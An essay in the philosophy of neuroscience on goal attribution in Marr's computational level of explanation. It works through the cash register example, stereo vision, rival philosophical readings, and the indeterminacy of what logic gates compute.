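# Goal attribution in Marr's computational level of explanation

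## Marr's three levels and the cash register

David Marr (1945–1980) was a British neuroscientist who studied vision. He held that nobody understands a brain system until they can say what it computes and why that computation suits its task. Researchers now call this the computational level of explanation. Marr put two levels beneath it. The algorithmic level covers the representations and procedure that carry out the computation, and the implementational level covers how physical parts, such as neurons or transistors, realise that procedure.

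An explanation at the computational level requires a statement of the system's task. To explain why a patch of cortex computes one thing rather than another, a scientist has to say what the patch is for. A goal attribution is a claim that a system has a particular task or purpose. Such claims are easy to make about machines, because the people who build them can say what they wanted, but nobody wrote a specification for the visual cortex. A scientist might look for its task in the wiring, evolution, or recordings of neural activity, or infer it from the assumption that the brain does its job well. Whether any of these methods can identify the task is open to dispute. The dispute also bears on a more ambitious hope, that a good enough model of someone's brain would show what that person wants.

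### What the recordings left out

By the late 1960s neurophysiologists had reason to be confident. They could record from single neurons, and had found that these responded selectively to particular stimuli. The physiologist Horace Barlow had found cells in the frog's eye that fired hardest at a small dark disc moving to and fro. Because frogs jump and snap at such discs, he suggested that the cells were bug detectors. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had sorted cells in the visual cortex by the patterns that drove them, and another group reported cells deeper in the visual pathway that responded to hands. In 1972 Barlow proposed that describing how each nerve cell responds to and influences others would be enough for a functional understanding of the nervous system.

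In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, Marr (1982) recalled that he had shared the excitement. In 1969 he had published a theory of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain, as a memory for motor skills, in which each of about 15 million large neurons could learn more than 200 patterns. A decade later he still thought something like it might be correct, but it disappointed him because it did not help anyone program a mechanical arm. The theory implied that a versatile arm would at some point need a very large and simple memory, but it did not explain why or what the memory should contain.

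Marr made the same complaint about recordings from single cells. Suppose someone found the fabled "grandmother cell", which fires only when one's grandmother comes into view. We would know that the cell exists, but not why the brain has it or how to build one out of the cells that feed it. Marr's test was whether a finding would let anyone write a program that did the same thing, and the discovery of hand-detecting cells had not let anyone program a hand detector. In *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, Marr (1976) had already asked what area 17, the part of the cortex that first receives signals from the eyes, was "actually doing".

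Marr moved to the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at MIT, where he found a version of the same gap in computer vision. To find edges, programmers had invented many operators, which are small calculations that a program repeats at every point of an image. No one had tried to prove which operator was best, and according to Marr no one could have, because nobody had stated precisely what the operators were supposed to do. Such a proof needs an objective, a quantity that the system is supposed to maximise or minimise. For an edge finder, it might be the average distance between the edges it reports and the real ones, or the number of real edges it misses. One operator could be better by the first measure and worse by the second, so the programmers would have had to choose which measure to use.

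### From the fly to three levels

The idea of levels came out of work on houseflies. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Tomaso Poggio (2012), who developed the idea with Marr, recalls that he and Werner Reichardt had studied how flies steer by sight. Their 1976 paper distinguished the level of single cells and circuits, the level of algorithms, and the level of the animal's behaviour. Poggio and Marr discussed the scheme at length that spring, and Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation as the top level. Poggio thinks Marr was right, but regrets that the fly paper's advice to study a nervous system at all its levels at once nearly vanished in the process.

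A computation in Marr's sense includes a claim about what a behaviour achieves, which an observer cannot get from a film of the behaviour alone. Reichardt and Poggio's equations give the turning force that a fly produces from the direction of a small moving patch in its visual field and the speed at which that direction changes. A fly that steers this way will intercept another fly a few inches away, but it will also sometimes chase a falling leaf or a distant elephant. The equations describe all of these chases equally well. Marr added a goal attribution to the equations when he wrote that the fly's built-in parameters are for another fly nearby, and that it wastes energy on leaves.

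The number of levels varied. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio, 1976) lists four: the computation, the algorithms, the mechanisms and the hardware. Marr explained the difference between the bottom two in his working paper of the same year. Hardware meant basic components such as transistors, neurons and synapses, and mechanisms meant the working units built from them, such as adders, multipliers and memories. His example was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. Its mathematical theory is the same however one computes it. An engineer with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will use a serial algorithm, the fast Fourier transform, while one with a laser and photographic plates will use a parallel optical method. *Representing Visual Information*, another of Marr's papers, has two levels, and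 *Vision* has three. Marr always put the computational level first, but in 2012 Poggio wanted to add learning and evolution above it.

*Vision* gives each level its own questions. The computational level covers what the goal of the computation is, why the computation is appropriate, and the logic of a strategy that could carry it out. The algorithmic level covers how the system represents its input and output and what algorithm turns the input into the output. The implementational level covers how the representation and the algorithm are physically realized.

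Marr thought that the levels constrain each other only loosely, so different facts call for explanation at different levels. The afterimage from staring at a light bulb has to do with the physical equipment of vision. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. The brain presumably has a network with two stable states, but a full explanation must also include the fact that the drawing fits two different solid shapes. Marr and Poggio gave up one algorithm for matching the two eyes' images after experiments on human perception counted against it, but they kept their computational theory unchanged.

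### The cash register

Marr used a supermarket cash register to show how the levels work together. The register adds numbers. Addition is a mapping from inputs to outputs, which takes the pair 3 and 4 to 7, for example. Its properties are the same whatever notation or method is used to do the sum.

The other half of the computational level concerns why the register adds prices rather than, for instance, multiplying them. Marr answered with four rules that a bill should obey. In these rules, a ∘ b stands for the total on two items priced a and b, with the operation ∘ not yet specified.

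1. Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing together with something costs the same as the something alone: a ∘ 0 = a. (Zero.)
2. The order in which the goods reach the cashier makes no difference: a ∘ b = b ∘ a. (Commutativity.)
3. Sorting the goods into two piles and paying for each separately makes no difference: (a ∘ b) ∘ c = a ∘ (b ∘ c). (Associativity.)
4. Buying an item and returning it for a refund costs nothing overall: a ∘ (−a) = 0. (Inverses.)

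Marr then claimed that these rules define addition, so that addition is the appropriate computation for the job.

At the algorithmic level, the designer has to choose a way of writing numbers. Thirty-seven is 37 in Arabic numerals, 100101 in binary and XXXVII in Roman numerals. Addition is easy in the first two and awkward in the last. With Arabic numerals, the designer can use the method taught at school, adding from the right and carrying when a column exceeds 9. A transistor-based register and a child with a pencil may both follow this method, but they differ at the implementational level. Marr's more striking example was a machine made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, which plays noughts and crosses by a standard algorithm that cannot lose.

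The four rules come from shoppers. Marr described them as rules that "we intuitively feel to be appropriate" for combining prices, and a customer who had to pay more because the bread was rung up before the milk would complain. An engineer who took the register apart could discover that its totals do not depend on the order of the goods, but not that they *should* not. Suppose that a worn part loses the carry, so that the register shows 32 for items priced at 17 and 25. The register still has a definite mapping from prices to totals, and it still obeys the laws of physics. We call it faulty because it is for billing customers and the customer owes 42.

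### Whether the four rules define addition

Marr called it a mathematical theorem that his conditions define addition, and people still teach the example that way: the University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a page of course notes, has an arrow running from the four rules to the theory of addition. A calculation shows that the claim is wrong as it stands. Take a shop that cubes the prices, adds the cubes and charges the cube root of the result:

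a ∘ b = ∛(a³ + b³)

An item priced at zero leaves the bill unchanged, because ∛(a³ + 0) = a. The order of the goods does not matter, and neither does their grouping, since both groupings of three items come to ∛(a³ + b³ + c³). A refund cancels a purchase, because a³ and (−a)³ sum to zero. So the shop follows all four rules, and it charges ∛91, or about 4.50, for items priced 3 and 4. Adding an item priced 5 brings the bill to exactly 6, whereas an ordinary shop would charge 12.

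Cut the Knot's *What Is Addition?* uses the same conditions to define a commutative group, a term that covers a whole class of operations.

A literal reading of Marr's third rule is fair and would exclude the cube-root shop, but it assumes the addition that the rule is supposed to justify. A customer who pays for the two items separately pays 3 and then 4, for a total of 7 instead of 4.50, so splitting the goods changes the amount. That total depends on adding the two payments in the ordinary way. The literal reading also gives a + b at once, which makes the other three rules unnecessary. Marr labelled the rule "associativity", which suggests that he meant the totals for the two piles to be combined using the shop's own rule, and the cube-root shop passes that test.

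Two more conditions repair the argument. One is continuity: a tiny change in a price should never make the total jump. *The associativity equation revisited* (1989) contains a theorem about operations on an interval of real numbers that are continuous, associative and cancellative. Cancellative means that if two bills come out equal after the same item has gone onto both, they were equal before, and this follows from Marr's rules, because one can refund the item. For every such operation there is a continuous, reversible rescaling of prices, F, such that

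a ∘ b = F⁻¹(F(a) + F(b))

Any shop of this kind is adding, though perhaps on a stretched scale. The scale is F(x) = x³ for the cube-root shop and F(x) = x for an ordinary shop.

The other condition is that n copies of an item cost n times as much as one copy. In the cube-root shop eight copies cost only twice as much as one, since ∛(8a³) = 2a, so the new condition excludes it. It excludes every other stretched scale too:

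- By the theorem, n copies of an item priced a cost F⁻¹(nF(a)). If this has to equal na, then F(na) = nF(a).
- Let c stand for F(1). Since m copies of an item priced 1/m cost 1, F(1/m) must be c/m, and n copies of that item give F(n/m) = c × n/m. So F multiplies every positive fraction by c.
- By continuity it multiplies every positive number by c, and by the refund rule every negative one.
- The total is therefore (ca + cb)/c, which is a + b.

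Real prices come in whole pence, so they allow a shorter proof that does not assume continuity. An item at 3p costs the same as three penny sweets, and an item at 4p costs the same as four. By associativity, the two items together cost the same as seven penny sweets, which is 7p.

So the example still works if we add an extra rule, which is a small correction for a cash register. But the extra rule is one more opinion about how shops ought to treat customers, and shops often depart from it, as when they sell three items for the price of two. A register that applies such an offer correctly is working correctly, although it no longer simply adds up the prices on the labels. The appropriate computation depends on the shop's pricing policy, which one learns by asking the shopkeeper.

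No one sets rules for vision as a shopkeeper does for a cash register, and Marr used facts about the physical world in place of the pricing rules. Poggio explained in a 1981 memo that many problems in vision have no definite solution without general assumptions about the visible world, for example that it consists mostly of solid objects and that only one of them can occupy a given point at a time. Such assumptions narrow down the mappings that would solve a problem, but only once someone has specified the problem. Marr himself specified the underlying task of vision as deriving properties of the world reliably from images of it. He did not deduce this task from physics, which would be the same if eyes served some other purpose.

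### Mapping and purpose

Much of the trouble comes from the word "function", which has two meanings. In mathematics a function is a mapping, such as the one that takes 3 and 4 to 7. In biology the function of a part is its purpose, which the part can fail to fulfill. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes the computational level as specifying a system's "goal or function", and a reader could take the phrase in either sense. When the worn cash register lost the carry, its mapping changed but its purpose stayed the same, which is why it needs repair. One mapping can also serve many purposes, since a machine that adds prices could also add the weights of parcels.

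Marr wanted his top level to cover both what a system computes and why. In *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, Shagrir and Bechtel describe the "what" part as the exact mapping that the system computes. The "why" part has to show that this mapping suits the task in the system's environment. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) complain that most commentators have dealt only with the "what". Cooper and Peebles (2015) prefer to treat the two as independent questions wherever possible. Shagrir and Bechtel also think that scientists usually need observation or experiment to identify a mechanism's task, and that they often revise their description of the task while they work out the mechanism.

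In the best-known passage of his chapter, Marr compared a scientist who hopes to explain perception from neurons alone to one who hopes to explain how birds fly from their feathers alone. The structure of feathers and the shapes of wings make sense only once we understand aerodynamics. Similarly, he thought, anatomy and physiology could explain how cells in the retina come to respond as they do, but not why that pattern of response is sensible. The comparison is persuasive about the need for a theory of the problem, but it assumes that the problem is flight. Aerodynamics applies to falling leaves as well as wings, and feathers also keep birds warm. A biologist explaining a duckling's down would use a theory of heat loss, and could not have learned from aerodynamics that this was the theory to use.

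Pillow (2024), in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful as a framework*, cites the feathers as evidence that Marr unduly favoured the computational level. He grants that starting from the problem has worked in easy cases. In 1948, for example, Lloyd Jeffress proposed how a brain could locate a sound from the difference in its arrival time at the two ears, long before anyone had experimental evidence for such a circuit. Pillow thinks the method failed for hard problems such as recognising objects. Marr's own vision algorithms were dead ends, and programs that learn from large sets of images overtook them. Neuroscientists recording from the brain also found things that no theory of the problem had predicted, such as grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places as an animal moves.

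This is a strong argument about the order in which to do the work, and Marr's record in computer vision does not support his position. But it does not remove the need to attribute a goal. Pillow's own explanation of the failure is that it is difficult even to formulate a meaningful description of the problem to be solved in object recognition. And a neuroscientist who has found an unexpected kind of cell still has to find out what, if anything, it is for.

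Philosophers of science call a choice between incompatible hypotheses underdetermined when the evidence fits them equally well. This can happen with the cash register in two ways. Someone who knew only that a shop obeyed Marr's four rules could not tell whether it used addition or the cube-root rule, but a single receipt for items priced at 3 and 4 would settle the matter. Suppose instead that one person believes a machine is for billing customers and another believes it is for adding up the weights of parcels. Both expect it to add, so they agree about every total it will print, and even a complete record of its inputs and outputs would not help them resolve their disagreement. To make progress, they would have to look beyond the machine to who put it there and what those people complain about when it goes wrong.

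## Whether a computational theory has to state a goal

Marr and Poggio's theory of stereo vision relies on a few facts about solid objects, so it is a good test of whether facts about the world can supply a task as well as a way of doing it.

### Sixteen pairings

A person's two eyes view a scene from slightly different positions, so an object appears at slightly different places in the two retinal images. This difference, called disparity, is large for a finger held against the nose and small for a distant tree, which makes it a useful guide to depth. But the brain cannot measure an object's disparity until it has worked out which points in the two images come from the same thing. Vision scientists call this the correspondence problem.

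Marr illustrated the matching problem with four dots. Each dot in the left eye's image, L1 to L4, could match any dot in the right eye's image, R1 to R4, which makes 16 possible pairings. Of these, 4 are correct and 12 are false targets. The dots look alike, so nothing in the images favours pairing L1 with R1 over pairing it with R3. Yet people manage to match points even in highly ambiguous scenes.

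Marr and Poggio proposed that the visual system computes a pairing that meets two conditions:

- Uniqueness: a dot in one image matches no more than one dot in the other.
- Continuity: disparity varies smoothly almost everywhere in the image.

A small calculation shows how far the conditions narrow the possible answers. Suppose the dots are evenly spaced on a flat board facing the viewer, and pairing Li with Rj gives a disparity of i − j. With no conditions, one could accept or reject each of the 16 pairings separately, which allows 2¹⁶ = 65,536 answers. If every dot must have a partner, uniqueness cuts these to 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24. Only one of the 24, which pairs each Li with Ri, has the same disparity for all four pairings. Swapping the partners of L1 and L2, for instance, gives disparities of −1, 1, 0 and 0, which would put one dot in front of the board and another behind it.

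### An explanation with a condition attached

Both conditions come from facts about the physical world, not from geometry. Uniqueness holds because a point on a physical surface has only one position in space at a time. Matter comes in separate objects whose surfaces are generally smooth compared with their distance from the viewer, which is the basis for continuity. Depth jumps at the boundaries between objects, but these take up only a small part of the image.

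For Shagrir and Bechtel, the "what" of this theory is the pairing that meets the two conditions. The "why" is the connection between those conditions and the surfaces around us, which explains why such a pairing joins points that belong to the same object.

To show how the environment matters, they imagine a world where objects have spiky surfaces. Depth there changes almost everywhere, so the correct pairing of L1 with R1 might have a very different disparity from the correct pairing of L2 with R2. There might be no pairing that satisfied continuity, and if there were one, there would be no reason to think it correct. A visual system like ours could still compute the same mapping in that world, but it would no longer be matching points.

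The surface facts thus support the claim that if the task is to match points, this pairing is a good way to do it, but they do not establish that matching is the task. A factory inspector, for example, might look for burrs, the tiny spikes that a cutting tool can leave on a metal plate. The plates are smooth almost everywhere, as continuity requires, but a system that favours smooth disparities will tend to smooth away the burrs the inspector wants to find. Only the task has changed in this example, since the surfaces and the mapping are the same as before.

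A brain should match points because disparity gives depth, which is useful for reaching and for avoiding obstacles. Each reason justifies one task by assuming that another is worth doing, so a theorist who explains this way always starts from some task that the explanation does not justify.

Explanations of this kind can still be informative. The philosopher Frances Egan, in *Vision*, describes a similar case from the work of Marr's student Shimon Ullman. Ullman proved that three views of four points, not all in one plane, are enough to determine the three-dimensional shape of a rigid body. Most things around us are fairly rigid, so a visual system that assumes rigidity can work out their shapes quickly, although it will probably get the shape of a moving mass of jelly wrong. An experiment could test this prediction, but the predicted failure is a failure to recover shape, a task Ullman took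 as given.

### Four readings of the computational level

Philosophers disagree about how much of this belongs to the computational level, and so about where the goal comes in.

On the most common reading, the computational level specifies a task in terms of what the system represents. In stereo vision, for example, the system starts with representations of points in two images and ends with pairs of points that come from the same things in the world. Daniel Dennett identified the level with his own "intentional level", which describes a system by what its states are about. In *Cognitive Science as Reverse Engineering* (1994), he called Marr's name for it misleading. William Ramsey likewise takes the level to specify what needs explaining, and leaves the explaining to the algorithmic level.

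On this reading, the computational level contains the goal and little else. But the goal appears there as a question for the lower levels to answer, so nobody working at the computational level has to defend it. Shagrir and Bechtel object that physiologists had found cells sensitive to oriented lines long before Marr wrote his theories, so a level that merely described such tasks would be trivial. The stereo case supports their objection, because a level that contains only the task leaves out the constraints of uniqueness and continuity. These constraints are not part of the problem, since one can understand the problem without having thought of either. They are not an algorithm either, since different procedures can find a pairing that meets them, and Marr and Poggio themselves replaced one such procedure with another.

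Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, describes a common strategy in cognitive neuroscience that centres on mathematics. A scientist starts with a capacity to explain, proposes that the brain computes a certain mathematical function, and shows how computing it amounts to exercising that capacity in the normal environment. For example, people may reach for a cup by subtracting the hand's position vector from the cup's. Vector subtraction is not specific to hands, and Egan regards this generality as perhaps the strategy's greatest virtue. We already understand subtraction, so we can make sense of varied movements once we recognise it in them.

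Describing what the brain represents then becomes optional. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, Egan calls such a description a gloss, an informal account that theorists adopt because it is useful. The same internal state of a frog correlates with flies, frog food and small dark moving things. Egan thinks theorists may say the state means any of the three, depending on whether they are explaining the frog's place in its environment, its survival, or how it catches prey. Whether a state is accurate or mistaken also depends on the gloss. The mathematical theory of stereo vision therefore distinguishes pairings only by whether they meet the conditions, and does not count any as false targets.

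Egan thinks the goal comes before the theory. A reader of her summary objected that calling something in a frog a prey-catching mechanism already interprets it. Egan agreed that theorists describe the capacities they want to explain in terms of what an animal sees or knows, and that their goals "obviously predate their theorizing", but she denied that the explanation itself has to use those terms. Her reply is fair as a claim about what an explanation contains, although without a target capacity a theorist could not tell which of the system's many regularities to explain. The goals she mentions also belong to the scientists rather than the frog.

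Nico Orlandi's (2026) review, *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, argues that our failure to settle exactly what a toad's neurons represent does not show that they represent nothing. An aneroid barometer can serve as an altimeter or a tyre gauge, but Orlandi thinks what matters is what a state represents, and is designed to represent, within its own system. We can easily find out what a barometer is designed for because it has a maker, but answering the same question about a toad requires the kind of goal attribution that Egan keeps out of her theory.

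Even the mathematics may be less self-contained than Egan's account requires. Shagrir, in *On Egan’s Conception of Computation*, discusses an electronic gate with two inputs. Suppose its output voltage is low when both inputs are low, and high otherwise. If a high voltage stands for "true", the gate computes OR, since its output is true when at least one input is true. If a low voltage stands for "true", the same gate computes AND, since its output is low only when both inputs are. If the gate is connected to touch sensors on the two sides of a mechanical arm's grasping surface, which description explains the arm's movements depends on whether a touch produces a high or low voltage.

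Shagrir concludes that what the voltages represent helps determine which mapping the gate computes. Other philosophers say the mapping depends on the gate's causal links with neighbouring parts, or on the environment. The example shows that the mapping depends on facts outside the gate, but not that it depends on a goal, because a link to a sensor is not a purpose.

Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver treat the computational level as an unfinished description of machinery. Piccinini announced their argument in a blog post, *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*. They hold that an analysis of what a system does is a sketch of a mechanism that leaves out some structural details, and that it becomes a full explanation when scientists fill them in. Uniqueness would then be a placeholder for whatever in the brain stops a dot from having two partners.

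A finished mechanistic explanation describes parts, their activities and their organisation, but not a goal. The goal matters earlier, because mechanists identify a mechanism by the phenomenon it produces, and someone has to choose that phenomenon. Shagrir and Bechtel reply that the computational level describes how a system relates to its surroundings, not what is inside it. Marr's theory of stereo vision supports their view, since it relies on the fact that surfaces are mostly smooth, which no amount of detail about the cortex would supply.

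Shagrir and Bechtel themselves hold that the level joins a mapping to facts about the environment. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015), in *The Non-Redundant Contributions of Marr’s Three Levels of Analysis*, apply this to the control of eye movements. As Egan notes, people can hold their eyes still at an arbitrary position for twenty seconds or more, even in complete darkness. A network in the brainstem seems to make this possible by turning brief signals about the eye's velocity into a lasting signal about its position. Position is related to velocity by integration:

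position now = starting position + ∫ velocity dt

An eye that turns at 20 degrees a second for half a second moves 10 degrees. The network adds up its velocity signals in the same way, so its output tracks the eye's position. The "why" is this similarity between relations in the brain and relations in the world, as Shagrir had argued in *Marr on computational-level theories* (2010). If the network factorised its inputs instead, the eyes would not move to the right place.

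The words "right place" express a goal. On this reading, the theory includes the goal as one of the two things that the "why" connects. But the similarity does not make controlling the eyes the network's task, since a water meter also integrates when it turns a rate of flow into a volume, and its task is not to control eyes.

Shagrir and Bechtel sometimes write as if the environment also settled the task, saying that the world "both sets the task and determines the resources" for performing it. Their example is animal heat, which scientists tried to explain for a hundred years. Around 1930, the scientists recognised heat as a waste product that an animal cannot use to do work, and turned instead to ATP, the molecule in which cells store the energy they release from food. But calling heat waste assumes that the point of the process is to make energy available for work. No one who studies brown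 fat, a tissue that burns fuel to keep newborn babies warm, would call its heat a waste product.

In *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience*, Aliya Rumana argues that Shagrir and Bechtel conflate a task with one solution to it. A task has correct and incorrect responses, and a good description of it should let us recognise any solution, including those that no brain uses. Finding the edges of objects in an image is a task. Marr's method of marking sudden changes in brightness is one solution, and in the real world it misses rounded edges and responds to glare. We could not count these as mistakes if carrying out the method were itself the task. Similarly, a stereo vision system that favours continuity may pair the wrong points near an object's boundary, where depth jumps, even though it is computing the same mapping as always.

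Rumana also finds some circularity in Marr's account of edge detection. Marr inferred the retina's task partly from how its cells fire, and then inferred its circuitry partly from that task. A good fit between task and mechanism is less impressive when a theorist has used each to work out the other. Rumana prefers to study cases in which scientists can describe the two independently, such as how a barn owl locates sounds. Independent descriptions would remove the circularity, but a scientist would still need grounds for saying that the owl's circuit is for locating sounds.

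### The sorting maze

All of these philosophers need a goal, even if only to choose what to explain. In *Theory Before the Test*, van Rooij and Baggio (2021) offer a way to do without one. They define a capacity as a more or less reliable ability to turn some initial state into a resulting state. A computational-level theory of a capacity specifies the possible inputs, the possible outputs and a mapping from one to the other. A theorist may also interpret the mapping as rational or optimal, but they call any such interpretation "just an add on". In their view, later modellers turned Marr's "why" into a demand that every computational theory describe the best way to serve a rational goal.

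Their example is a maze that sorts people by height. Six people enter on the left and walk to the right. Whenever two of them meet at a junction, they compare heights, and the shorter turns left and the taller right. They come out in order of height, whoever they are and whatever order they went in. None of them needs to know that they are being sorted.

For example, suppose a smaller version has three lanes, and the people entering them are 180, 170 and 160 centimetres tall, from left to right.

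1. The people in the left and middle lanes meet and change places, which gives 170, 180, 160.
2. Those in the middle and right lanes meet and change places, which gives 170, 160, 180.
3. Those in the left and middle lanes meet again and change places, which gives 160, 170, 180.

The same three meetings will sort any three people, because the first two always bring the tallest to the right-hand lane and the third puts the other two in order.

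Van Rooij and Baggio are right that this analysis does not depend on a purpose. A river also sorts, dropping gravel where the current slackens and carrying fine sand further, and we can explain how it does so without supposing that rivers are for sorting. The explanation can even include a conditional "why", because the river sorts stones only where stones of different sizes need different currents to move them. Similarly, we can say that people can pair points that come from the same object, and that a certain mapping would produce this result because surfaces are mostly smooth, without saying what the visual system is for.

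Someone still has to choose which capacity the theory explains. The maze also brings strangers together, so a host might use it to introduce guests. The host's theory of the maze would have a different output, a list of who met whom, and would be just as accurate as the theory of sorting. Van Rooij and Baggio accept that even a first sketch of a theory must identify "the capacity of interest". They think this is rarely difficult, because we know that people can learn languages and find their way around before we do any experiments, just as everyone knew that apples fall before Newton explained it.

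So their reply moves the scientist's interest into the choice of which capacity to study. Choosing a topic does not make a claim about the system, so two scientists who choose differently do not contradict each other, unlike two people who disagree about whether the maze is for sorting or for introductions. To that extent, the reply does remove the goal attribution.

It also removes some of what people use goal attributions to say. If some of the walkers fail to meet at their junctions, the maze will sort them imperfectly. Van Rooij and Baggio still credit the maze with a capacity for sorting, because the people come out in better order than chance would produce and the order would be perfect if everyone met. "Imperfectly" here means only that the result falls short of a standard the theorist picked. Some people who grew up with a squint cannot see depth from disparity. On a theory of the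 kind van Rooij and Baggio recommend, these people lack a capacity that most others have. An eye doctor who says their vision has gone wrong makes a further claim, which depends on what the visual system is supposed to do.

Another of their examples is harder to keep free of goals. An animal leaves home, visits several feeding sites and returns, and van Rooij and Baggio describe its capacity as finding an order of visits in which the food it collects at least equals the cost of the travel. They add that they could have formalised a good trade-off differently, and their alternatives can give different answers. Suppose that an animal has three possible trips:

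| Trip | Food | Travel cost | Food minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| C | 14 | 9 | 5 |

All three trips pass the original test. An animal that collects as much food as it can for a travel cost of no more than 9 will choose C. One that travels as little as it can while collecting at least 6 units of food will choose A, and one that maximises the difference between food and travel cost will choose B.

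Van Rooij and Baggio do have ways to narrow the choice without appealing to purpose. Their original problem is as hard as the travelling-salesperson problem, for which the time needed grows exponentially with the number of sites, so no animal could solve it for more than a few. They suggest that the capacity might be limited to, say, five sites. But with so few sites an animal could follow any of the three rules, so the limit does not help us choose between them. Observing which trips the animal makes would help, though they warn that data leave such theories grossly underdetermined and advise theorists to start from plausible candidates.

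The three candidates here all come from thinking about what would make a foraging trip good. Van Rooij and Baggio accept that assumptions about rational goals may help a theorist think of hypotheses. A scientist can therefore guess at a goal to find a mapping and drop the guess once the mapping fits the animal's behaviour. The finished theory would describe how the animal chooses its trips without implying that it ought to choose them that way.

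Marr wanted to say more than this, for instance that a fly wastes energy when it chases a leaf.

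## Whether the wiring fixes what is computed

Two people can agree about everything a circuit does physically and still disagree about which mapping it computes. The wiring can therefore leave open the circuit's mapping as well as its purpose.

### One device, two logic gates

Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* describes an electronic device with two inputs and one output. Its voltages are low (0 to 3 volts), medium (4 to 6) or high (7 to 10). The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise.

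| | Input 2 low | Input 2 medium | Input 2 high |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Input 1 low** | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **Input 1 medium** | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| **Input 1 high** | Medium | Medium | High |

To use this device for logic, an engineer has to count each voltage as either 0 or 1. If only high counts as 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the device is an AND gate. If medium also counts as 1, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the device is an OR gate. When one input is high and the other is low, the output is medium. An engineer using the first rule will record that 1 and 0 gave 0, and one using the second will record that 1 and 0 gave 1, though both have read the voltmeter correctly.

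The wiring does exclude one way of grouping the ranges. Suppose an engineer counts medium as 1 and both low and high as 0. Two low inputs give a low output, so 0 and 0 give 0. But a low input and a high one give a medium output, so 0 and 0 also give 1, and a mapping can't have two outputs for the same inputs. The device's behaviour is consistent with the other two ways of splitting the three ranges into two groups.

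Shagrir's gate with the touch sensors also switched between AND and OR, but only because people could disagree about which voltage stood for "true". In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir separate that question of interpretation from the question of how to group the voltages. They describe another device with three voltage ranges, which computes OR on one grouping and exclusive OR, whose output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, on another. Swapping 0s and 1s turns AND into OR but never turns OR into exclusive OR, so this disagreement is not just about labels.

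The argument has three premises:

1. The wiring fixes which output voltage follows each pair of input voltages.
2. To say that a device computes a mapping such as AND, one must also say which voltages count as the same.
3. More than one grouping is consistent with everything the device does.

So the wiring alone does not fix which of these mappings the device computes. This claim is much weaker than the one made famous by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, that almost any physical object can count as carrying out almost any computation. Their critics replied that a legitimate grouping of an object's states must fit its causal structure and put physically similar states together. Both readings of Shagrir's device pass that test, because each puts neighbouring voltages together and applies the same grouping to inputs and outputs.

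### What might choose the grouping

Joe Dewhurst rejects the second premise. He thinks a device's physical structure determines what it computes, and that "AND" and "OR" are logical descriptions people add afterwards. In *The indeterminacy of computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) object that this ties computation too closely to particular voltages. On his view, an AND gate that runs on 0 to 10 volts and one that runs on 50 to 100 volts would compute different things. So would an electrical gate and a hydraulic one, although a main reason for talking about computation is to describe what differently built machines have in common.

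Dimitri Coelho Mollo avoids this problem by identifying the computation by its pattern and ignoring the specific voltages. On his view, Shagrir's device computes a single mapping with three values, and so does anything else with the same pattern. This works well for a device with three sharply separated voltage ranges. But the ranges already group different voltages together, since 7 volts and 10 volts count as the same, and a neuron's voltage often varies smoothly.

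David Chalmers accepts the conclusion but doesn't consider it a problem, because some systems may perform more than one computation. The two descriptions of the device are compatible once each engineer states a grouping. But a neuroscientist who wants to explain an animal's behaviour by what a circuit computes will still want to know which computation matters to the behaviour.

Shagrir thinks that the device *implements* both mappings but usually *computes* only one, and that what its states represent determines which. His paper *In defense of the semantic view of computation* calls the argument from multiple implementation the "master argument" for this view.

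Suppose the inputs come from two smoke detectors, whose voltage rises with the amount of smoke, and the output goes to a bell. If the bell needs at least 7 volts, it will ring only when both detectors find thick smoke, like an AND gate. If it needs only 4 volts, it will ring when either detector finds a moderate amount, like an OR gate. For Shagrir, the relevant fact is that some output voltages mean "fire" and others do not.

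Shagrir complained that Egan, who treats content as an optional gloss, had not yet explained such cases. In her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, Egan accepts that facts outside the device bear on how it reacts, but says these are ordinary causal facts. The bell example supports her view, because an electrician can find the voltage at which the bell rings without knowing that the ringing means fire.

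Causal facts about the next component do not always settle what the device computes. If the device is wired to a bell that is silent at low voltage, rings softly at medium and loudly at high, the bell has a different response to each of the device's three outputs. We therefore cannot tell from the wiring whether a soft ring counts as an alarm. We could trace the effects further, to whether people leave the building, but then we would have to decide where to stop.

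Gualtiero Piccinini determines what a device computes by what it contributes to the goal of the mechanism that contains it. If the alarm's purpose is to clear the building at any sign of smoke, a soft ring counts and the device computes OR. This gives a definite answer, but nobody can fully identify the mapping without attributing a purpose.

### Adding and multiplying in a locust

Fresco and colleagues do not think this indeterminacy needs to be resolved. They suggest that brains may exploit it by using one circuit for several tasks, through the different mappings it supports. They credit the engineer Ralph Slutz with a similar example from about 1950, and work out how common the indeterminacy is when the labels 0 and 1 can be swapped.

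A mapping is immune if the exchange leaves it unchanged. Negation is immune, for example, since it turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Of the 16 mappings from two binary inputs to one binary output, 4 are immune. For n inputs the proportion is

1 / 2^(2^(n−1))

which is one in 65,536 for five inputs. This calculation gives every possible mapping equal weight, so it is a poor guide to how often the problem arises in real neurons.

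Two descriptions of what a device computes can also both be true when its quantities vary smoothly. A slide rule adds two lengths by putting them end to end. But the marks on its scales are spaced logarithmically, and log 2 + log 3 = log 6, so someone who reads the marks has used the same movement to multiply 2 by 3.

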